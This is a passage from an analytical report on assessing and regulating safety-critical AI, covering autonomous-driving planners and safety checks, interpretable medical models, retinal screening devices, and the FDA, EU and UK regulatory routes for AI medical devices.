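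*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that when the rear car brakes harder, the formula can miss collisions that happen during braking, because it only checks that the cars' stopping positions don't overlap. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry travelling at 24 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the car needs almost 10 metres because it is faster than the lorry for about the first two seconds. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard, so an assessor has to check that the assumption holds wherever the developer applies the formula.

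### Whether intermediate concepts save data

Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) also make a statistical argument for built-in structure in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They start from much the same arithmetic as the rule of three and add that training an end-to-end system may need far more examples than testing it.

Now suppose that a crash requires several things to go wrong at once. The camera detector misses a vehicle, the radar detector misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If T such events have probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

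P(all of them) ≤ c^T × p₁ × … × p_T.

The number c limits how much more likely each event becomes once the others have happened, and is 1 if the events are independent. If three events each have a one-in-a-million probability and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of events grows, but a tester only has to measure each fairly common event separately.

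For a target of one failure in a billion inputs, an end-to-end system needs about 3 billion examples without a failure. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, three components with c = 1.1 need only about 18,000 examples on which none of them fails.

But those 18,000 examples can't show that c is 1.1. Suppose each component fails once in a thousand inputs, and 1% of those failures come from something like thick fog that disables all three. The system then fails once in 100,000 inputs, ten thousand times the target rate, and the test would probably contain no such case. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant software.

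Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend the assumption by noting that dangerous vehicles are close and so easy to see, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than straight ahead. That is reasonable for most cars, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is both dangerous and hard to see. They also assume that the system almost never fails when every module works, and give a burst tyre as an example of such a failure. Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from an interaction between two functions, suggests that these failures are more common than they assume.

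Defenders of end-to-end learning reply that it needs no labels for the intermediate steps, so developers can use far more data. Recent theory about language models that reason in steps also weakens the claim about training. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks in which the final answer is trivial to learn although the intermediate step takes many examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed for end-to-end learning grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and doesn't grow at all if the training data include the steps. In that setting, leaving out the steps can increase the number of examples needed, but not exponentially. These results apply only to training models that repeat one learned step. They don't help an assessor confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, and the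 difficulty of doing so is the stronger half of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument.

### Rule-based and learned planners

The nuPlan simulator allows a direct comparison of planners. It recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving and gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. A planner gets up to 100 points for progress, comfort, safety margins and keeping to the speed limit, and usually gets zero for a scene in which it causes a crash.

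A planner that drove by simple rules easily won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which had 25 teams. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built the planner, PDM-Closed, around the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old. PDM-Closed follows the centre of the lane, simulates 15 combinations of five speeds and three sideways positions for four seconds, and picks the best. If the best one would still crash within two seconds, it brakes hard. The winning version had a learned add-on, but this changed only the part of the path beyond two seconds, which the simulated car never used. When the researchers let the add-on correct the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

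Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed. *CaRL* (2025) came close to its score using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error to earn a reward. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a planner that learned in broadly the same way and scored higher than PDM-Closed. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined PDM-Closed with a learned planner and did about as well as DriveRL. The table gives scores on the same 1,118 scenes.

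| Planner | Source of its driving behaviour | Other traffic replays the recording | Other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in the 2023 comparison | Recorded human driving | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Car-following formula | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Recorded human driving | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning with a written reward | 91.3 | 90.6 |
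| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning with a written reward | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| Mosaic | Rules and a learned planner | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The CaRL figures are its developers' own. *DriveZero* lists it at 93.9 and 93.1, which would put it ahead of PDM-Closed.

DriveRL was trained without imitating human drivers, but people wrote its reward. The reward includes penalties for serious events such as crashes, a bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. The six scores are multiplied together, so high scores on some can't make up for a very low score on another. The planners in the table that only imitate recorded driving still score below PDM-Closed. The nuPlan results are therefore better evidence for putting rules in the training objective than for learning without rules.

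The benchmark also favoured PDM-Closed. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's, it never changes lanes, and the reacting traffic uses the same car-following formula as the planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with more realistic, learned driver models. On scenes chosen because PDM-Closed did poorly on them, its score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead, with 90.6 to 88.5.

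### What the companies do

Waymo trains its driving model end to end but doesn't rely on it alone. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange learned signals that people can't read, but the model also outputs objects, their properties and the road layout in a readable form. A separate onboard layer uses such information to check each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws.

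The same document describes the layer as "AI-based" and favors data over "brittle human priors". An assessor would therefore need to know which checks are plain code and which are learned. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because newer rivals hope to catch up by using end-to-end models. Waymo's own layered system has driven past school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

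Mobileye uses RSS to limit what its planner may do. Its published safety architecture adds a primary system that proposes an answer, a "guardian" that checks whether the answer is valid, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't. An error gets through only if two of the three fail together, so this argument also depends on how independent the parts are.

In January 2026, Nvidia described a similar arrangement for a Mercedes-Benz car. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, while a conventional system runs in parallel as a guardrail.

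Wayve and Tesla leave more of the driving to the network. Wayve promotes a single end-to-end model that needs no detailed maps or hand-coded driving rules. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, one network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this choice with the example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. This is usually dangerous, but sensible when the road ahead is clearly empty. He argued that people make this judgement easily but can't write it down as code.

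That is a good argument against making rules choose the path. It is weaker against a rule that only forbids entering the oncoming lane when a vehicle is approaching or the view is blocked. Such a rule would allow the car to avoid the puddle, and an engineer can test it. An assessor should ask how often any outer layer intervenes and how often it is right. If it almost never intervenes, the model may be very good, or the layer may be missing the same things as the model.

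### The model that learned asthma was good for you

Written knowledge can also correct a medical model. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

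In the records, patients with asthma who caught pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted a low risk would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because nobody could tell what similar patterns it had learned. Doctors could delete the bad rule from the readable model.

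Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

The model also has terms for some pairs of features. Training determines the shape of each function, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. The model was about as accurate as the best methods that people could not interpret. It too had learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but this time a doctor could see that in the graph and either set asthma's contribution to zero or redraw the graph.

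It is safer to edit the model's treatment of asthma after training than to remove asthma from the records and retrain. After retraining, other features that often go with asthma may take over its effect. The edit will make the model look slightly worse on past patients, because those with asthma did survive more often. An assessor who relied only on test accuracy would therefore prefer the dangerous version. Someone who knows how the hospital treated these patients has to supply the reason for the edit.

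This kind of editing works because each input, such as age or asthma, means something to a doctor. Individual pixels in an X-ray don't, so a developer who wants similar control over an image model has to create meaningful features first.

### Two ways to build a retinal screener

IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, uses expert-defined features. Doctors recognise the disease by small bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. IDx-DR has separate detectors for these signs, and a further step combines their outputs into a decision. Experts chose the signs, and the detectors were trained to find them. Valentin describes the first autonomous screening device, approved in 2018, as using machine learning but not deep learning. That is misleading if it refers to IDx-DR, because the company's trial report says the detectors are neural networks.

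An earlier change to the system shows how much the learned part contributed. On Messidor-2, a public set of retinal images, a version without deep learning caught 97% of the cases that needed referral but correctly cleared only 59% of the other patients. A version that used neural networks as detectors caught the same share of referral cases and correctly cleared 87% of the others.

Google trained a single network, which it later used in Thailand, to predict the severity of the disease directly from retinal images. Doctors graded about 128,000 images for the training, but the network wasn't told which signs to look for. On Messidor-2 it caught 96% of cases and cleared 94% of the other patients. The difference in false alarms between it and IDx-DR may be partly due to the two teams using different doctors to decide the right answers, but there is no sign that the expert-defined features made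 IDx-DR more accurate.

The American trials support the same conclusion. IDx-DR's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the minimum results it had to achieve were set beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018. The later systems EyeArt and AEYE-DS learned more directly from images than IDx-DR did.

| System | FDA decision | Cases detected | Other patients correctly cleared |
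|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 2018 | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt | 2020 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| AEYE-DS | 2022 | 93.0% | 91.4% |

These trials show that a system can pass this kind of trial with or without separate lesion detectors. Because they were run separately with different patients, their results can't tell us which system is best.

The detectors may make the system harder to fool. In 2018 Shah, Lynch and colleagues made tiny changes to retinal images to cause a wrong diagnosis, and found that networks that judged the whole image were much more vulnerable than a system built from lesion detectors. However, several of the researchers had ties to the company behind IDx-DR, and deliberate tampering is a less pressing danger in most clinics than poor lighting, which the study didn't test. A more practical benefit is that an assessor can check each detector separately, for example by comparing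 the bleeding detector's results with images in which specialists have marked the bleeding, and find out which signs the system tends to miss.

### When the rules are wrong

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 mph, and firm braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres.

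The design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. Another rule made the system wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and it detected this one only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

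An assessor could have found both of these rules in the design documents and asked what would happen if someone crossed elsewhere. Written rules have this advantage over a network, in which a similar assumption would be invisible, but it helps only if someone asks the question. A model trained on ordinary city driving might have done better, because recordings contain many people crossing where they shouldn't.

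In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while following a usually sensible programmed rule to pull over after a minor collision. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. According to Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and didn't recognise that she was under the car.

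The rule did not require the car to find out where the person was before moving, a step any driver would take for granted. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after crashes like this one. Deleting the rule would not have been a good remedy, because a car that stays in a traffic lane after every slight knock is a hazard.

One way to find missing rules is to search accident reports. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) does this for collisions between aircraft on the ground. Language models turn incident reports into simple logical facts, image models do the same for routine traffic, and a solver looks for rules that fit every accident and no routine case. The rules are readable and scored 23.6% higher than a purely neural method on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. However, experts still choose the terms in which the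 program can express a rule. If "pedestrian outside a crossing" isn't among them, the program can't produce a rule about it, however many reports it has. The program also discards examples that it can't reconcile with those already accepted. Most of these may be errors by the language model, but an unusual accident could be discarded for the same reason.

### What rules make checkable

When the planner is a separate set of rules, an assessor can replace it and see which crashes disappear. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, an end-to-end model that also reports the objects it detects. The study kept UniAD's perception, replaced its learned planner with 16 textbook ones, and ran them all in a simulator with realistic camera images. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best one raised the score from 32.0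 to 41.8 out of 100, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so perception alone can't explain those crashes. The cause of the other 151 is unknown, because the textbook planner may have failed due to its own flaws. It did no better than the learned planner when another car steered straight at the vehicle. UniAD is also an older model, and some newer learned systems score higher than the best textbook planner.

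An outer layer also makes individual decisions traceable. In Mosaic, a rule-based planner and a learned planner each propose a path, and a shared check rejects any path expected to cause a crash within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard. The log records which planner's path was rejected and why. Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for either planner alone, although part of the improvement came from stronger emergency braking. The check uses a forecast in which everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction, so it can approve a path that becomes dangerous when another driver turns. An engineer can see this weakness in the code and substitute a better forecast.

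Mosaic's tests supplied the exact position of every road user, but on a real road a learned network usually has to estimate it. The RSS check, like the simple braking controller, is only as reliable as that estimate. If the rule requires a gap of 70 metres and the network places the car ahead at 75 metres when it is really 60 metres away, the check approves a gap that is 10 metres too short. Neither a proof nor a code review would find the error, because the rule and its code are correct. The developer has to compare the network's estimates with independent measurements, in the weather and on the roads where the car will drive.

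## How medical regulators decide

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical model must first tell the FDA the model's intended use, including what it does, for which patients, and who acts on the result. For example, a company could sell the same network for detecting brain bleeds on CT scans either as a tool that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue or as one that makes the diagnosis without a radiologist. A missed bleed would delay the reading in the first use, but may send the patient home in the second.

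The intended use largely determines the risk class. Class I is for low-risk devices, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. The company then takes one of three main routes, depending on the class and whether a similar device is already on the market.

### Three routes to the US market

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one, called the predicate |
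| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | Stated controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | This particular device is reasonably safe and effective, usually on the basis of clinical trials |

By law, a new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate only if the two have the same intended use. If the new device's technology is different, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For a tool that sorts scans, the company usually gets these data by running the software on archived scans. For a diagnostic aid, it often has radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool.

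De Novo is for new types of device. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets special controls, conditions that later devices of the same type must meet, and the new device can serve as a predicate for them. IDx-DR took this route in 2018, and EyeArt then used IDx-DR as a predicate.

None of the three routes requires or forbids a particular way of training. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." IDx-DR and EyeArt, for example, learned in different ways, and both are on the market. A data-only model could use any of the routes, and human-guided training doesn't qualify a model for an easier route.

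Reviewers still ask where the company collected the data, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how the company established the right answers for the test.

### What evidence companies have provided

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study that counted 1,430 of them up to December 2025, including 331 authorised that year. Most of them, 1,376 (96%), went through 510(k), and the remaining 54 went through the other two routes. About three-quarters are for radiology. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total has since passed 1,500. These counts are approximate because the FDA finds the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its own documents.

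In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 medical AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use records collected before the test. None of the 54 devices the researchers classed as high-risk had a reported prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site.

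The second, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), covered 903 devices. It found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of them, of which 41 were prospective and 12 randomised. In a 2026 comment to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America still described prospective trials of AI devices as "relatively lacking" (RSNA).

A public summary can leave out studies that the reviewers saw, so these figures are better evidence of what a hospital can find out than of what the FDA knew. A retrospective test is enough for some purposes, such as exposing the pneumonia network's shortcut, but it can't reveal practical problems like those in the Thai clinics. The lack of multi-site tests is the more worrying gap, because such tests cost much less than a trial and catch a common failure.

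### Weak evidence passed down a chain

Critics of 510(k) object that a predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, which was compared with a still older one. Small losses can then add up, as they do with non-inferiority margins. The technology can also change a lot over such a chain. In 2023 Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI.

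Such a comparison can look odd. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, compares it with an earlier insulin system called d-Nav and classifies UpDoc under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function. The summary lists "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", but the company did submit software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes.

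The FDA answered part of the criticism in April 2026, when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device stopped working properly. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency replied that one clearance doesn't show that a company will develop its next device well. For one type of detection software, the FDA had first put on hold every submission it cleared over several years. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had a similar device on the market.

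That is good evidence that reviewers examine each device's own tests instead of relying on its predicates. It doesn't show that the standard is high enough, since a manufacturer can fix the paperwork, repeat the test and still have a device that is only as good as a mediocre predicate. The retinal screeners are a better answer to the critics, because the special controls for that type of device require clinical performance data. EyeArt therefore needed its own results even though IDx-DR had already passed a trial. A chain of comparisons is much less dangerous when every new device must also pass a test of how well it detects the disease.

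### Aidoc's triage tool

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared a tool from the Israeli company Aidoc that checks CT scans of the body for urgent problems (FDA, 2026). It is a Class II device for triage and notification, which alerts clinicians to suspicious scans so they can read those first. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers trained the algorithm on images labelled for the presence of each finding, so it relies on what this report earlier called expert or mined labels.

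Aidoc tested the software alone, without measuring what clinicians did with its alerts. The study used archived scans from six American sites and covered 11 conditions, according to Innolitics. For diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* gives the criteria and the results:

| Measure | Required | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Above 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.997 to 1 |
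| Cases detected | Above 80% | 98.6% | 95.1% to 99.8% |
| Other patients correctly cleared | Above 80% | 98.5% | 94.7% to 99.8% |

The tool passed easily, but a tool that missed nearly one case in five could also meet the requirement. Such a lenient requirement is easier to defend for triage than for diagnosis, because someone still reads every scan. According to the record of a closely related Aidoc product, it is not a diagnostic device and clinicians must view the full images (Innolitics). A missed case should therefore stay in the ordinary queue, as it would have without the software. But a radiologist who relies on the alerts may leave unflagged scans for longer, and a test of the software alone can't detect this.

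The intervals imply a test set of roughly 144 patients with diverticulitis, of whom the tool missed two, and 133 without it, of whom the tool wrongly flagged two. If the six sites contributed equally, each supplied about 24 patients with the disease. Even a site with no misses could then have a true miss rate of up to 12%, so the study is weak evidence of how well the tool works at any single hospital.

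About half of these patients had diverticulitis, a much higher share than in most hospitals. If 2% of the patients scanned had it, the tool would correctly flag about 20 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 15, so more than 40% of its diverticulitis alerts would be false. The tool also looks for other conditions. If each of the 11 had the same false alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 15% of patients with none of the conditions would still set off at least one alert. False alarms probably overlap, which would lower that figure. An assessor should ask for the share of healthy patients who get any alert, because that determines how often the tool disrupts the queue.

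### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

Aidoc's tool produces alerts rather than text. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text or images and can respond differently to the same input. The government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of autumn 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

UpDoc appears to contradict this. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's summary of the device does not mention a language model. It describes one service that talks to the patient and a separate clinical service. A clinician sets the insulin plan, and the software calculates each dose from it.

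Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from the summary and a patent that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the dose. If so, both statements can be true. DataGuidance reports that in 2024 an FDA committee defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the device's output or functionality. The agency may not consider the language model integral here.

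This design puts written rules around the part that could do the most harm, much like the outer layers in cars. It also makes the device easier to certify, because engineers can test the dose calculation like ordinary software. But if the language model records a blood sugar reading of 180 as 118, the fixed protocol will calculate the dose for 118. An assessor would want a measured error rate for the recording step, and the public summary doesn't give one.

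Some generative devices are in use without premarket authorisation. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts selected companies from this requirement while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through a voice agent. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to tools that draft radiology reports. This status gives companies faster contact with reviewers but doesn't permit them to sell the tools.

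### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. It isn't policy or draft guidance, and the FDA says it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal guidance may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance documents followed years later.

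The FDA is considering a new approach because ordinary testing relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For a device that accepts any question, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing someone to do something, to taking action under supervision or alone. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk, although the software only gives information. When software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving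 treatment for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to directive advice would not make it less directive. Software for patients may count as riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as harm, which guards against excessive caution.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence, loosely modelled on the way doctors qualify. It has two parts, and a device's risk would determine how much of each it needs. The first is benchmarking, in which the company tests the finished product outside the clinic on up to ten elements. Three concern safety, such as recognising emergencies and staying within the product's role. Four concern clinical skill, two concern whether performance holds up with reworded questions and different groups of patients, and one applies only to software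 that carries out tasks by itself.

The second part is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' records;
- running it on current patients while hiding its output from staff;
- having trained actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which may be randomised.

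The comparison with doctors is useful up to a point. A doctor who passes a hard exam has also spent years with patients and can nearly always handle easier cases, so passing is evidence of much more than the exam tests. A model's exam score is weaker evidence, because chatbots can do well in the lab and badly with volunteers. The second part of the FDA's approach therefore matters more. Trained actors would probably have exposed that failure if they had described their symptoms as vaguely as real patients do.

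Common benchmarks would let reviewers compare products, but developers could also train their models to score well on them. The FDA mentions the risk that test questions end up in a model's training data. It would accept a language model as the grader if the model is as independent of the developers as a human expert would have to be. Scores depend on the grader, as they do on HealthBench, so the agency would also have to specify which grader to use.

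Many companies will build on foundation models from other firms and know little about how those firms trained them. The FDA suggests a confidential file in which the model's developer could describe the training data, known medical failures and plans for announcing updates. A company could refer to the file in its own submission, but would still have to prove that its device is safe. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that model developers have little incentive to file.

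### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It says a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues after sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Its clients would benefit from the change, but its first argument is sound, because the earlier examples of distribution shift and retrained models show how quickly a premarket result can go out of date.

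The exchange also moves part of the risk to the first patients. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations. A premarket test of 300 conversations would have about a 22% chance of containing no such case. If the chatbot then has 20,000 conversations a month, about 100 people a month get dangerous advice. Clinicians who review a random 1% of the conversations would see about one of these cases a month on average, and none in more than a third of months. A larger premarket test would cost the company more but would be better for everyone else.

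When the FDA refused the radiology petition four months earlier, it cited the limits of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. A radiologist often can't tell whether an alert on a mammogram is false without a biopsy, so errors may not show up in routine use. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for evidence gathered before sale when errors soon become obvious and do little harm, but a poor one for a screening model whose missed cancers appear two years later.

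### What commenters told the FDA

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation (AMA). In policies adopted in June, its members had demanded transparency, audits and physician oversight of AI, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

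Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That position is hard to reconcile with relying on doctors to catch every mistake. If a device is safe only because someone checks its output, the evidence for its safety should include how often people notice its mistakes.

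For industry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. Without such criteria, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently or design them to stay just below a boundary. It also objects to the word "competency", which may suggest a general ability that nobody has tested, and asks for tests of the specific tasks a device performs. This objection is convincing, and such tests would help safety as well as industry. The Chamber also asks that software for patients not automatically count as riskier, but its case here is weaker because a patient often has nobody to check the software's answer.

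Lawyers have found other gaps. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how the two axes relate to the existing risk classes, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz argues that companies first need to know how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary, because pass marks should come from those requirements. Benchmarks don't remove this old difficulty of specifying what a network should do. Because American states license doctors, some legal experts also question whether the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's work (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

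Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, also wants oversight of general chatbots, even those not marketed for health. The two axes apply only to products that legally count as medical devices, so they would not cover those chatbots.

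### The European Union

In the EU, national authorities designate organisations called notified bodies to assess medical devices, and there is no central agency like the FDA for most devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a company whose device passes this assessment can put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. For the lowest-risk devices, the company declares conformity itself.

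The regulation classifies software mainly by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, which means a notified body must assess it. It is in Class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model cleared in the US as a moderate-risk device can therefore be in Europe's highest class.

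A company must also provide a clinical evaluation, which may draw on published studies, its own tests or data from an equivalent device. Equivalence is harder to use than in a 510(k) submission. The company must show that the two devices match technically, clinically and, where relevant, biologically. It must also have sufficient access to the other device's data, which competitors rarely provide. These requirements make a long chain of comparisons less likely. However, assessments by different notified bodies can vary, and the public usually sees less of the evidence than in the United States.

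A petition to the FDA claimed that American radiologists were missing out because of an "innovation gap" with Europe (AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*), but having more products to choose from doesn't show that the products are better.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. One of these duties directly affects models trained only on data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The developer must document where the data came from, look for harmful biases, and state what the data are supposed to measure. For example, a developer who used the cost of care to represent the need for care would have to document that assumption, and an assessor could then challenge it.

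The second duty is human oversight, which means people must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. This duty applies to use, not training, so a data-only model can comply if a clinician has real control over it. Expert help during training doesn't make up for a lack of that control. The law therefore lets developers train without demonstrations, expert feedback or rules, but they can't ignore who chose the data.

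These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start for August 2, 2027, but the EU's 2026 digital omnibus amendments postponed it to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed a separate reform of the device rules that would apply the duties to medical devices only through device legislation. Until the duties take effect, a notified body judges a model mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which contains little about training data.

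### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Great Britain accepts devices with the British UKCA mark and many with a CE mark. The 2002 regulations still place some diagnostic software in the lowest class, so its maker can declare conformity without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move much of it into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so a company that sells a model throughout the United Kingdom may have to satisfy both systems.

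## How vehicle regulators decide

Carmakers need an authority's approval before they sell a new car model in Europe, Japan or China. In the United States, they declare that the car meets federal safety standards and start selling it, and the regulator acts if it later finds a defect. American customers can therefore be using a driving system while European authorities are still testing it.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

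Type approval is an authority's approval of a design, which allows the maker to build any number of copies. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and parts, including driver assistance systems. Many of these approvals are valid abroad because, under a 1958 UN treaty, countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. A country may therefore have to admit a car that only a foreign authority has examined.

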